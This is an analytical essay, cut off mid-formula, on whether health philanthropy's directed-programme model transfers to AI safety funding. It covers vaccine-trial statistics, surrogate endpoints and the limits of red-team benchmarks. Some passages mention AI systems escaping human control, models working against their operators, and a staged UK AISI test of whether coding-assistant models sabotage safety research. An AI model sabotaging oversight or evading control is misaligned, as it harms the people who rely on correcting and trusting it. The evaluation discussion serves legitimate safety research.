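# Why the methods of health philanthropy may transfer poorly to AI safety funding

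## Directed programmes in health and the case for copying them in AI safety

A directed programme is a time-limited set of research projects that one person chooses and steers towards a stated goal. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, has funded work this way for more than sixty years, and other governments and some charities have copied it, including in medicine. In ordinary science funding, researchers usually propose their own questions, a committee ranks the proposals, and the winners work largely undisturbed until the grant ends.

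AI safety research aims to prevent serious harm from AI systems, including harm from systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. Philanthropists pay for much of the work done outside the AI companies. Their budgets have grown several times over in two years, and they cannot hire fast enough to spend the money, so directed programmes, which have a track record in health, look attractive to them. Whether such a programme would work for AI safety depends on what it needs from the field around it.

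### How a directed programme runs

Wellcome Leap, a nonprofit based in the United States, runs medical research this way. The Wellcome Trust, a large British health foundation, founded it to borrow DARPA's methods and has put $635 million into it since 2020. Its chief executive, Regina Dugan, is a former director of DARPA, where, according to Wellcome Leap, she oversaw a portfolio of $3 billion a year. In six years Wellcome Leap has run 18 programmes across 36 countries. Most of the programmes have budgets of about $50 million.

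Each programme starts from a numerical goal. Wellcome Leap asks for goals that are "measurable and testable", so that everyone will know whether the programme succeeded. Wellcome Leap's *The Missed Vital Sign* (2025) gives one programme's aim as cutting "the time a woman experiences heavy menstrual bleeding from 5 years to 5 months". The programme must do this without more unwanted surgery or more suppression of the menstrual cycle; otherwise a team could meet the target by operating on more women. It has to show only that better recording, measurement and treatment can shorten this time, and isn't expected to change a whole country's average by the deadline. That deadline comes from the programme's fixed length. Wellcome Leap's *Leap Women's Health* describes three-year programmes built around milestones.

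A programme director then takes charge. For heavy menstrual bleeding, this is Jackie Maybin. Directors at Wellcome Leap work out what research the goal requires, hold a competition for proposals and sign contracts with the winners. They make all the major decisions afterwards and can redirect or stop a team's funding. They come from start-ups, universities, companies and government laboratories, and their terms are deliberately short, at three or four years. ARIA, a British government agency with the same structure, also limits its directors' terms, and a member of its staff says in ARIA (2026) that the limit creates urgency.

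Some people who have led such agencies think the director's authority is the most important part of the model. The Institute for Progress' *Fund Organizations Not Projects* (2022) cites Arati Prabhakar, a former director of DARPA, for the view that empowered managers are a big part of why the agency works. The argument is that whoever designs the research should also control the money. This is an insider's testimony without a controlled comparison to support it, but it explains why the agencies guard that authority so closely.

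Several teams work at once, on different parts of the problem or on competing approaches to the same part. Mount Sinai, the New York hospital system, runs one of the 13 research projects in the bleeding programme. Teams stay at their home institutions, so nobody has to build a central laboratory, and they can propose to solve only part of the problem. Selection is quick. When Leap recruited teams for *In Utero*, its stillbirth programme, it allowed 15 days to review abstracts and 30 days to review full proposals.

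Once work is under way, the director checks it against milestones and makes stop decisions at planned points, continuing, changing or ending funding according to results. Wellcome Leap pays through contracts instead of grants for this reason. It expects to modify milestones, lose some teams and add others, and a director can end a project's funding over what a team delivers or how it works with the other teams. The numerical goal helps a good deal in justifying these decisions. A director who closes one project out of 13 needs a reason that the losing team can at least recognise, such as how far the project still has to go on an agreed measure.

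A donor to AI safety who copies Leap today is relying mostly on DARPA's record. Wellcome credits DARPA with the internet and GPS, and governments have plainly found its model persuasive. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Internationale benchmark van gecoördineerde onderzoeksprogramma's* (2026), written for the Dutch economics ministry, compares six agencies built on that model, including American ones for energy, health and intelligence. The model's record in medical philanthropy is much shorter. Wellcome expects Leap to miss some of its goals and will call it a success if it has produced a small number of breakthroughs by 2030, each in five to ten years instead of the usual twenty.

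### AI safety research and who pays for it

Some AI safety researchers build safety evaluations, which test models for harmful abilities or behaviour, such as skill at hacking or at designing a pathogen. Others look for training methods that make models honest, try to read a model's internal workings, or design safeguards that would hold even if a model were working against its operators. Berger and Oehlsen's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* also counts policy research and the training of new researchers as part of the work. The field's boundaries are unclear, and a draft of Schmidt Sciences' research agenda *SAFE-AI* (2024) included a note that "AI safety" is not a well-defined term.

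Four kinds of institution do this work. The companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, have their own safety teams. Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* describes research on the largest models as mainly the work of these companies. University groups work on more basic questions. Nonprofits such as Redwood Research and METR test models, investigate incidents and develop safeguards. Several governments have set up AI safety institutes. According to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, many of the people in these institutes first gained their experience on philanthropic fellowships and research programmes.

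Philanthropic money for all this was tiny until recently. 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, puts total donations in 2017 at around $9 million. Coefficient Giving, known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy, is now by far the largest donor, and most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. In Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* the figures for technical safety, security and the growth of the field are $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with over $1 billion expected in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in the whole of the year before. (80,000 Hours gives over $400 million for 2025, probably because it counts policy work as well.)

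The other funders are smaller, though some are growing faster. By rough public estimates, Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, directed about $60 million to the field in 2025 and may direct perhaps $350 million in 2026. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, gave the field nothing in 2025 and may give around $250 million in 2026. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, gave about $35 million in 2025, and Schmidt Sciences gave about $10 million. These sums overlap a little because funders sometimes pass money through one another. 80,000 Hours guesses that philanthropy had supplied less than $5 billion to the field in total by the middle of 2026.

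Much larger sums may follow. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reported that Anthropic would put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, worth $100 billion if the company reached a value of $2 trillion, and that the OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion. According to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, Anthropic has since listed on the stock market, and its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported that Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expected AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both companies listed.

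That figure covers every cause, and AI safety will get only a share of it. It may also be too high. In the Asterisk conversation *What should we do about all this AI money?*, the political theorist Rob Reich pointed out that in earlier waves of new wealth even the rich gave away only 1% or 1.5% a year, while the forecasts assume about 10%. The money could also shrink if AI companies lose value, which matters to a programme that signs three-year contracts. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that the field's older donors, too, hold much of their wealth in AI.

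### Why funders might want a ready-made model

Coefficient Giving says its main constraint is now staff time rather than money. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads some of its AI grantmaking, wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) that a new recruit would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that each unfilled post usually leaves that money unspent for another year. His teams had closed an open call for proposals because they lacked the staff to run it alongside their other work. One reader objected that he could name five organisations ready to absorb another $10 million each. Muehlhauser replied that some such groups were already in the queue, but nobody was free to investigate them.

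New donors have similar wishes. Reich told Asterisk that wealthy people in Silicon Valley want to be effective, to spend their money in their own lifetimes and to avoid hiring a large staff, and that they can usually manage two of the three. Leap seems to offer a way to do all three. In 2022 it had about ten employees and more than half a billion dollars to spend, according to Inside Philanthropy's *Why One of the Largest Health Funders Launched a Spinoff Research Organization*.

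But the saving is smaller than it looks. A director who spends $50 million over three years averages about $17 million a year, roughly half of what Muehlhauser expects from a beginner. At Leap's usual price, a billion dollars would pay for twenty programmes, more than Leap has ever run, and each would need a director good enough to lead it. In return, the funder gets a specialist who designs the work for a few years and then leaves, so it doesn't need to keep that expertise on its permanent staff.

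People in the field have been asking for something similar. *What's wrong with grantmaking*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises the current system for making applicants diagnose a gap in the field, design a project to fill it and nominate themselves to carry it out. A programme director would take over the diagnosis and most of the design. *Industrializing a small field* urges funders to decide what research they need and recruit people who work on something close to it, instead of mostly waiting for applications. Britain's ARIA already has a directed programme in the area, which Ammann sets out in *Safeguarded AI*.

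### The argument against copying it

The argument against copying Leap's programmes is that they depend on conditions that medicine has and AI safety lacks. Medicine has outcomes that people agree on and can count, targets that don't change while researchers work on them, and shared public infrastructure that lets many independent teams study the same thing. On this view, an AI safety funder who copies the programme structure gets the deadlines and contracts without the conditions that made them useful.

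Outcomes are much easier to measure in health than in AI safety. Researchers running a health trial can count clinical endpoints, which are outcomes that matter to patients in themselves, such as death or confirmed disease. Most of the harm that AI safety research is meant to prevent has not happened yet. In *AI safety prizes*, Delaney was pessimistic that anyone could specify a solution to the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend, in enough detail to write the rules for a prize. As a fallback, he proposed awarding a grand prize only if a panel of researchers agreed that someone had solved it. In global health, Coefficient Giving aims for grants that do over 2,000 times as much good per dollar as giving a dollar to someone earning $50,000 a year. 80,000 Hours reports that Coefficient Giving does not apply this multiplier to AI safety,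 where grantmakers rely on rules of thumb, gut feeling, colleagues' opinions and how similar grants turned out. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, justified billions of dollars for global health by the quality of the evidence behind it.

The complaint about moving targets is that AI changes much more in three years than medicine does. How menstruation works will not change during the bleeding programme. Berger and Oehlsen note that AI progress regularly makes its own benchmarks obsolete. Delaney thought that a prize for a particular research direction might matter much less within a year, and cited the decline of sparse autoencoders, a once-fashionable tool for reading a model's internals. To plan for this, Schmidt Sciences asked for results that would stay useful through rapid technical change, and also expected to revise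 its own agenda regularly.

Infrastructure includes access to the thing under study. No company controls access to pregnancy, and a hospital in Uganda can observe it as well as one in London. But if Schmidt Sciences is right that research on the largest models happens mainly inside the companies that make them, an outside director cannot simply hold a competition and send the winners to study those models. Infrastructure also includes institutions. Wellcome Leap acknowledges that its programmes depend on a strong base of discovery science and on organisations that can spread the results. Berger and Oehlsen say AI safety is short of both people and institutions, and contrast it with climate science, which has tens of thousands of researchers, and nuclear safety, which has decades of institutional knowledge.

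All three claims are probably true in part, but medicine is less tidy than the argument implies. The bleeding programme's director did not start with an established measure, since part of the programme's aim is to create a routine way of measuring menstruation. Wellcome Leap itself warns that the kind of opportunities it pursues can expire, because either the problem or the science changes. Some parts of AI safety are also easier to measure or reach than others. Some questions have countable answers, and outsiders can download, run and inspect open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public.

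The claims also apply to different parts of a programme. Without an agreed measure, a director loses the main defence for stopping a project but can still spot a gap and recruit people to fill it. A target that moves every few months harms a three-year numerical goal much more than a three-month milestone. Closed models restrict who can take part and what they can test. A funder might fix some of that by negotiating access for its teams, but access would not fix a bad measure. Parallel teams and short contracts may therefore suit AI safety well even if Leap's kind of headline goal does not.

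## How a health programme measures success

The claim that medicine can count its outcomes holds up best in late-stage vaccine trials, such as the phase 3 trial of the tuberculosis vaccine M72/AS01E (M72), which the Gates Foundation and Wellcome are funding now. Phase 3 is usually the last and largest round of testing before regulators decide whether to approve a product. The trial shows what a funder gains from a good measure of success and how much work has to come first. It isn't a directed programme, though, because it tests a single finished vaccine and has no director choosing between teams.

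### Counting cases in the M72 trial

Tuberculosis killed 1.23 million people in 2024, and the existing vaccine, BCG, gives teenagers and adults little protection. Many people carry the bacterium for years without symptoms, and the developers of M72, a candidate vaccine, hope it will stop this dormant infection from turning into lung disease. The Gates Foundation's research institute, Gates MRI, runs the M72 trial. According to Gates MRI's *Gates Medical Research Institute and the Serum Institute of India Reach Agreement* (2026), the trial enrolled 20,000 people aged 15 to 44 at 54 sites in South Africa, Kenya, Malawi, Zambia and Indonesia.

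Each person was randomly assigned to receive two injections, a month apart, of either the M72 vaccine or a saltwater placebo. Neither the participants nor the investigators know who received which. If far fewer people fall ill in one group than in the other, the vaccine is therefore the most likely reason.

*A Phase 3, randomized, double-blind, placebo-controlled, multicenter, clinical trial* (Dagnew, 2025) counts a person as ill if they have at least one symptom, such as an unexplained cough or fever, and at least two positive laboratory tests for the bacterium in sputum collected before treatment. Clinics in Malawi and Indonesia can apply this rule in the same way, whether or not the people applying it want the vaccine to work.

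Researchers report the result as vaccine efficacy, the proportion of cases that the vaccine prevents:

VE = 1 − RR

RR is the risk ratio, the risk of disease among vaccinated people divided by the risk among unvaccinated people. If 2% of the placebo group and 1% of the vaccine group fell ill, RR would be 0.5 and VE would be 50%. (The trial itself uses a hazard ratio, which compares how fast people fall ill in each group and so allows for those who drop out early. For a disease this rare, the two come out almost the same.)

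The funders decided to pay for this trial because of the results of an earlier, smaller one. Van Der Meeren, Hatherill and colleagues (2018), in *Phase 2b placebo-controlled trial of M72/AS01E candidate vaccine to prevent active tuberculosis*, gave M72 or a placebo to 3,573 infected adults in Kenya, South Africa and Zambia. After a little over two years, they had counted 10 cases in the vaccine group and 22 in the placebo group, an efficacy of 54.0%. After three years, the efficacy was 49.7%. The *Project Brief* from Wits RHI, a South African institute that runs one of the phase 3 sites, gives a 95% confidence interval of 2.1% to 74.2% for the three-year figure. The data were therefore consistent with a vaccine that prevents anywhere from almost none to three-quarters of cases.

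The result also depended on what the researchers counted as a case. Efficacy rose to 70.3% when Van Der Meeren and colleagues counted only people with two positive tests, and fell to 29.2% when they counted everyone whose doctor had diagnosed tuberculosis and decided to treat it. The looser definition probably included people with other illnesses, which no tuberculosis vaccine could prevent. Some of the difference may also be luck, since the strict count had only 22 cases. The phase 3 trial uses the strict definition. Even in a vaccine trial, someone has to choose the measure, but the result is protected because the investigators chose it before they saw the data and anyone can check whether they kept to it.

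They also set the threshold for success in advance. According to Wits RHI, the trial succeeds only if the whole 95% confidence interval for M72's efficacy lies above 10%. The earlier trial's test was easier because it only had to rule out zero efficacy, and with a narrower 90% interval.

This pass mark turns into a simple question about where the cases turn up. Suppose the two groups are the same size and an unvaccinated person's risk is 1 unit. A vaccinated person's risk is then 1 − VE, and the total is 2 − VE. The expected share of cases among vaccinated people is

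(1 − VE) ÷ (2 − VE)

If a vaccine is useless, half of the cases should be among vaccinated people. The trial will run its main analysis once it has 110 cases, so the table also shows how many of them to expect in the vaccinated group.

| True efficacy | Share of cases among vaccinated people | Expected number out of 110 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 55 |
| 10% | 47% | 52 |
| 50% | 33% | 37 |
| 55% | 31% | 34 |

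With only ten cases, the gap between 47% and 33% is one or two people, and luck could easily produce it. A standard approximation gives the number of cases that would separate the two:

n ≈ [1.96 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 1.28 √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² ÷ (p₀ − p₁)²

Here p₀ is 0.474, the share if the vaccine prevents 10% of cases, and p₁ is 0.333, the share if it prevents 50%. The 1.96 limits a vaccine with a true efficacy of 10% to about a 2.5% chance of passing, and the 1.28 gives one with a true efficacy of 50% a 90% chance. The trial therefore needs about 127 cases.

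The trial's target of 110 cases is slightly lower because its designers assumed a slightly higher true efficacy, 55%. *Design and feasibility considerations for a phase 3 efficacy trial*, by Dagnew, Noble and colleagues, reports simulations in which 110 cases gave at least a 90% chance of success. The approximation gives about 93 cases for 55% efficacy, so 110 leaves some margin. By the same approximation, M72 passes if no more than about 41 of the 110 cases are in vaccinated people, an observed efficacy of about 40%. If the true efficacy is 50%, M72 has roughly an 85% chance of passing. A funder can calculate all this before the trial starts, including the chance that a good vaccine fails.

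The designers chose to rule out an efficacy of 10% or less, which required 110 cases. A higher bar, ruling out 25% or less, would have required 185. Dagnew and colleagues expected 110 cases to take three and a half to four years to appear, and 185 to take five and a half to six years.

A trial must be very large to produce even 110 cases. The simulations assumed that 0.4% of infected people would develop the disease each year, so 9,000 infected people would produce about 36 cases a year. Cases are so rare among people who have not yet caught the bacterium that Dagnew and colleagues estimated a separate trial would need about 134,800 people, and ruled it out. The main result will therefore cover only people who are already infected and don't have HIV. For everyone else, the trial will mostly measure safety and immune responses.

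Enrolment finished in April 2025, eleven months ahead of schedule, according to Gates MRI's *The Phase 3 Clinical Trial of the M72/ASO1E tuberculosis (TB) Vaccine Candidate*. Good management can speed up recruitment, but the investigators then have to wait for people to fall ill. As of July 2026, Gates MRI expected results in late 2028 and the first applications to regulators in 2029. By then M72, which the drug company GSK originally developed, will have been in development for about 25 years.

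### When a vaccine misses its target

An agreed endpoint can also show that a product has failed. India's medical research council tested two other tuberculosis vaccines, VPM1002 and Immuvac, in the PreVenTB trial. It recruited 12,717 people who were at high risk because they lived with a recently diagnosed patient. BMJ Group's *Trial assesses safety and effectiveness of two new TB vaccines* describes how the researchers split them into three equal groups to receive VPM1002, Immuvac or a placebo, and followed them for 38 months. Despite the pandemic, 96.7% completed the follow-up.

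Neither vaccine met the main goal, which was to reduce confirmed tuberculosis anywhere in the body. Treatment Action Group (2026), an activist research organisation, gives VPM1002 an estimated efficacy of 21.4%, with a 95% confidence interval from −8.9% to 43.2%. A negative efficacy means more cases among vaccinated people. VPM1002 missed the goal because the interval includes zero. Immuvac did not protect people either. India's drug regulator had already refused to register VPM1002 in 2025.

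The trial showed that VPM1002 did not meet the standard its investigators had set, which is often enough for a funder to decide whether to keep paying. The trial doesn't rule out a useful vaccine. An efficacy of 30% or even 40% would fit the data, and a vaccine that good might be worth having against a disease this common.

The investigators still want policymakers to consider two findings, according to CIDRAP's *TB vaccine candidates offer limited protection in phase 3 trial*. VPM1002 seemed to halve tuberculosis outside the lungs, with 12 cases against 24 in the placebo group, and it seemed to protect children aged 6 to 14. Treatment Action Group was more cautious. The confidence interval for efficacy against disease outside the lungs ran from 0.8% to 75.2%, so it only just excluded zero. The investigators analysed ages 6 to 14 only after seeing the data. Their plan had instead specified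 a group aged 6 to 18, in which VPM1002 showed no effect.

Each extra comparison raises the risk of a false success. If a vaccine does nothing and each comparison has a 5% chance of looking significant, 14 independent comparisons have a 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%, chance of producing at least one false success. Van Der Meeren and colleagues had 14 subgroups in the earlier M72 trial and put the risk at between 51% and 77%, depending on how strict the test was. They found an efficacy of 84.4% in people aged 25 or under and 10.2% in older people, and warned readers to interpret such results cautiously.

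A clear endpoint limits what people can argue about in a trial, though it doesn't end all argument. The PreVenTB investigators wrote down their main goal and age bands in advance, so outsiders could see which findings came later. A director deciding whether to stop a project needs the same protection, because teams facing closure have good reason to look for a subgroup in which their project worked.

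### Surrogate endpoints

Few research programmes can enrol 20,000 people and wait four years for an answer. Many use surrogate endpoints, quicker measures that stand in for the outcome that matters. Dean, Neufeld and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data*, give the usual reasons: clinical endpoints such as death or advanced disease can be expensive to measure, require invasive procedures or take years to appear. Tuberculosis researchers also face the problem that few people fall ill. As *A Year in Review on Tuberculosis and Non-tuberculous Mycobacteria Disease* explains, some trials now look for a lasting change in a blood test for infection, because infection is much more common than disease.

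A surrogate has to correlate with the outcome and also predict how a treatment will affect it. Grey hair predicts death quite well, but dyeing it doesn't prolong life. A blood marker can track a disease closely among untreated patients and still be a poor guide to a drug's effect, because the drug may change the marker without changing the disease, or may affect the patient in ways the marker doesn't reflect.

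Dean and colleagues state the condition that a surrogate must meet. Once a researcher knows a patient's marker after treatment, learning whether the patient was in the treated or the untreated group should add no information about what happens to the patient later. They write it as

Y ⟂ D | X

where Y is the later outcome, X is the marker and D is the group that the patient comes from. The symbol ⟂ means that Y and D are independent, and the bar means "given". For this to hold, everything the treatment does to the outcome has to show up in the marker. That is a much stronger requirement than a close correlation, and nobody can test it from the marker alone. Researchers can gain confidence from past trials that measured both the marker and the outcome, but a new drug may work differently from the old ones.

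The best-known case of a surrogate misleading doctors comes from heart medicine. People who have had a heart attack are more likely to die if they also have frequent extra heartbeats. The drugs flecainide and encainide suppress those extra beats, so doctors prescribed them in the hope of preventing deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) then compared deaths on the drugs with deaths on a placebo, and more patients died on the drugs. If two patients have equally steady heartbeats but only one is on flecainide, that patient is in more danger. Knowing who got the drug therefore still adds information, so the surrogate fails the condition above.

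Regulators still use surrogates, because patients can die while they wait for longer trials. Under accelerated approval, the US Food and Drug Administration lets some drugs onto the market based on a surrogate while the company runs a longer trial. Dean and colleagues note that many of these drugs never win full approval after researchers test them against real clinical endpoints. Some of those later trials may have been too small to detect a real benefit, so a drug's failure to win full approval doesn't always mean the surrogate was misleading. But the record is poor enough that a promising surrogate result shouldn't count as proof that a treatment works.

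*VPM1002 Fails to Show Noninferiority to BCG in Tuberculosis Prevention Trial* (Hoffman, 2026) reported on the priMe trial, which compared VPM1002 with the older BCG vaccine in 6,940 newborns in five African countries. The investigators counted babies whose blood test for infection turned positive, rather than cases of disease. They found 184 in the VPM1002 group and 150 in the BCG group. To succeed, the trial had to rule out an infection rate more than 25% higher with VPM1002 than with BCG. It failed because the data were consistent with a rate up to 53% higher.

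But the investigators could not say with much confidence what this meant. They had planned for 632 infections but recorded 334, even after adding a year of follow-up, and they ended the trial early. The blood test results also did not match confirmed tuberculosis, and babies in the VPM1002 group were about a third more likely to live with someone who had the disease. The surrogate was supposed to save time, but in this trial it was too slow and hard to interpret.

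Researchers who don't fully trust a surrogate can partly correct for its error by measuring the surrogate in everyone and the real outcome in a small sample. The sample shows how far off the surrogate tends to be, and they can subtract that error from the overall result. Dean and colleagues use a version of this method to correct predictions made by AI models. The method needs at least some real outcomes, which makes it hard to apply to AI benchmarks that stand in for harms that have not yet happened.

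### What In Utero delivered

Directed health programmes usually work further from the count of final outcomes than the M72 trial does. Wellcome Leap's stillbirth programme, *In Utero*, is a good test of how measurable their outcomes are, because few outcomes are easier to define than a stillbirth. It launched in 2022 with $50 million. In *It's time. Women have waited long enough*, Dugan (2025) wrote that the programme had set out to halve stillbirth rates by finding better ways to measure, model and predict how a pregnancy develops.

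The programme produced tests for conditions that can lead to stillbirth. According to Wellcome Leap (2026), researchers at the University of Cambridge found markers in the mother's blood for three of these conditions: poor growth of the fetus, diabetes in pregnancy and pre-eclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure. A team at the University of Edinburgh worked on eye scans that could reveal blood vessel damage in conditions such as pre-eclampsia. In 2025 Wellcome Leap said that a blood test could predict the three conditions with more than 80% accuracy as early as the twelfth week of pregnancy. In January 2026 it brought in Medicines360, a women's health organisation, to turn the research into products. No regulator had approved any of the tests at that point.

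Wellcome Leap's announcements of these results include no figure for stillbirths prevented, so whether *In Utero* succeeded depends on which version of its goal one uses. Wellcome Leap has also described the programme as an effort to create methods of measuring and predicting development in the womb, and it has done well at that. The tests are a surrogate for the goal as Dugan described it, and nobody yet knows how good a surrogate they are.

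The word "accuracy" is one reason for doubt. If a condition affects fewer than one pregnancy in five, a test that gave every woman a negative result would be right more than 80% of the time. The Cambridge test is presumably much better than that, and Wellcome Leap may be using the word in another technical sense. To judge the test, a health ministry would need to know how many of the affected pregnancies the test detects and how many healthy women it wrongly flags.

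A second problem is that the complications the tests predict are associated with only about half of all stillbirths, according to Wellcome Leap. Even if the tests caught every one of those pregnancies and doctors saved every baby, the stillbirth rate would fall by about half, which is the programme's entire goal. If the tests caught 80% of them and treatment saved, say, half of those babies, the rate would fall by about 20%. An accurate test can prevent a stillbirth only if a midwife or doctor can act on the result, for example by monitoring the woman more closely or delivering the baby early.

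*In Utero* has no result for stillbirths because it had no tests to put into a trial when it began, and its $50 million paid for finding them. A trial of practical size could count enough stillbirths. By the formula from the M72 trial, it would need about 90 to tell a halving from no effect. In the United States, where more than one birth in 150 is a stillbirth, a trial with about 18,000 pregnancies would produce that many, and it would be slightly smaller than the M72 trial.

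Another Wellcome Leap programme, Q4Bio, dealt with the same shortage of time by choosing a goal that could be reached sooner. The $50 million quantum computing programme ran for 30 months and offered a $5 million grand prize for showing that a quantum computer could beat the best ordinary methods on a problem in biology or health. A $2 million prize was open to any team that ran its application on a quantum computer of a set size and showed a clear path to that advantage. In April 2026 Wellcome Leap announced that one of the six finalists had won the smaller prize and none had won the grand prize. That is an unusually clear result for such a short programme, although someone had to judge what counted as a clear path. The result concerns what quantum computers can do, and it will be years before anyone knows whether patients benefit.

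Wellcome Leap has now started a second programme, Uzima, to pursue its original goal for stillbirths. It announced Uzima with the Gates Foundation in October 2026, and each is contributing $50 million over the first three years. Uzima aims to show that selected countries, starting in sub-Saharan Africa, can halve their stillbirth rates over the next decade. It will build on the tests from *In Utero* and add other tools, including ultrasound scans that AI helps to interpret and sensors that warn of trouble during labour. The wider range makes sense because the tests alone would miss many stillbirths.

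The ten-year timeline is probably realistic. Uzima will spend its first three years choosing the tools and checking that they work, before countries begin to use them widely. Regulators still have to approve the new tests, and health workers have to learn when to trust them. Uzima will also need a good comparison, because stillbirth rates can fall for other reasons, such as better roads to hospitals or rising incomes. The October announcement named no countries, starting rates or comparison groups. If Uzima's organisers settle those points before the work begins and the countries record stillbirths reliably, by the late 2030s anyone will be able to look up whether the rate has halved.

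## Why AI safety has no equivalent of a clinical endpoint

Evaluators can judge whether Uzima has worked by counting stillbirths. Donors to AI safety often want to prevent events that have never happened, such as a pandemic that terrorists design with a model's help, or AI systems escaping human control. The rate of these events is zero today whether or not the research is any good. Researchers also can't run a trial like the one for M72, which continues until 110 people fall ill, because nobody would agree to wait for even one catastrophe.

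AI safety programmes therefore measure stand-ins. Some score models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. Others ask a model for dangerous help hundreds of times and report how often it gives a harmful answer. Others stage a situation in which a model could misbehave and count how often it does. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, describes a staged test of this kind for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. The researchers gave four models the role of coding assistant inside an AI company and found no confirmed case of a model sabotaging safety research.

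These measures are all what medicine calls surrogate endpoints, and no past trial can show how much a better score lowers the risk of a catastrophe. The *In Utero* researchers can at least check their blood tests against later births. The AI measures also have faults that would matter even if a catastrophe were easy to define.

### Rare harms and clean results

Suppose a model receives n dangerous requests and never gives a harmful answer. Let p be its true harm rate, the chance that it answers any one request harmfully. If the requests are independent of one another, the chance of a clean result is

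(1 − p)ⁿ

A clean result is compatible with many values of p. The usual 95% upper bound is the value at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians use the rule of three to estimate how high a failure rate could be when a test finds no failures. AdvBench, a widely used benchmark, has 520 harmful requests. A model that refuses all of them could still give harmful answers to up to 0.57% of similar requests, or one in 174. Over a million such requests, it might give more than 5,000 harmful answers.

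Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how much a clean result should change anyone's mind. She compares two possibilities: the model has a harm rate of p, or it is a safer model with half that rate. A clean result is less likely from the worse model, by a factor of

Λ = [(1 − p) ÷ (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

Kaur converts this factor into bits, where each bit of evidence halves the odds that the model is the worse one. If the worse model's harm rate is 1%, a clean result on 520 requests provides 3.78 bits, which lowers the chance that the model is the worse one from 50% to about 7%. If the rate is 0.1%, the same result provides only 0.375 bits, and the chance falls from 50% to about 44%. At that rate, the worse model would average only about half a harmful answer in 520 requests, so a clean result isn't surprising from either model.

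A larger benchmark helps only if harm is not too rare. Halving the odds that a model is the worse of the two takes roughly 1.39 ÷ p clean answers, where p is the worse model's harm rate. Kaur takes 100,000 requests as the most that a tester could realistically run, which is too few to halve the odds if the harm rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. This limit depends partly on her choice of a safer model with half the harm rate. Comparing the worse model with a perfectly safe one would lower the limit to about 0.7 in 100,000, which would not change the conclusion much.

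Kaur also calculates how often an unsafe model would pass by luck:

| True harm rate | 520 requests | 2,100 requests | 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 81.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 36.8% |

The largest of the eight public test sets that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 items. Her results are encouraging for common harms. A model that gives harmful answers 1% of the time has less than a 5% chance of giving 299 clean answers in a row, and seven of the eight sets have at least 299 items. If a model gives harmful medical advice once in every hundred conversations, a programme director could set a numerical target for reducing it and check the result within days, much faster than in a vaccine trial. Rare and very serious harms, which are the reason many donors fund the field, are harder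 to measure. Kaur says the true rates of help with biological weapons are disputed and mostly unmeasured, and she doesn't claim that they fall below her limit.

The rarity of harmful answers also changes which results a funder should want. For harm rates below about 0.13%, finding one harmful answer in 520 is stronger evidence than finding none, so a programme that rewards teams for finding no harmful answers in that range is paying for the weaker evidence.

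The calculations also assume independent trials, and real benchmarks rarely meet that condition. Their authors often write many requests from one template, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the next. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of requests by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the average number of requests in a group and ρ is the correlation between answers within a group. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so 520 requests carry about as much information as 274 independent ones. Groups of 25 would reduce that to about 153.

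More skilful testing would help more than a longer list of requests. Kaur gives the example of an expert attack that succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the attack fails, the failure provides 3.17 bits of evidence, as much as about 4,400 clean answers at a harm rate of 0.1%. The whole attack counts as one trial, even if it includes a hundred attempts, because each attempt builds on the last. The percentages are illustrative. To find real ones, testers would have to try the attack on a reference model known to be dangerous. Kaur notes that AI companies routinely build such models but almost never publish how often their attacks succeed against them. A funder could usefully pay for these measurements.

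Testers also have to choose the right requests, just as the M72 trial had to recruit the kind of people who might later receive the vaccine. Kaur compared two popular benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark requests resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the queries. Those queries came from ordinary users, so the benchmarks may still be close to what attackers send. Nobody has published a large collection of real attacks that would show whether they are.

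### Safety scores that rise with capability

A directed programme could meet a target for a safety score without doing any useful safety research, because many of these scores improve whenever companies build more capable models. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how often safety scores rose with capability among the models of the time.

They first gave 26 chat models twelve tests of general ability, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the scores on a common scale and then looked for the weighted mix of the twelve that best separated the models. Statisticians call this mix the first principal component. The capability score of model i is

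Cᵢ = w₁zᵢ₁ + w₂zᵢ₂ + … + w₁₂zᵢ₁₂

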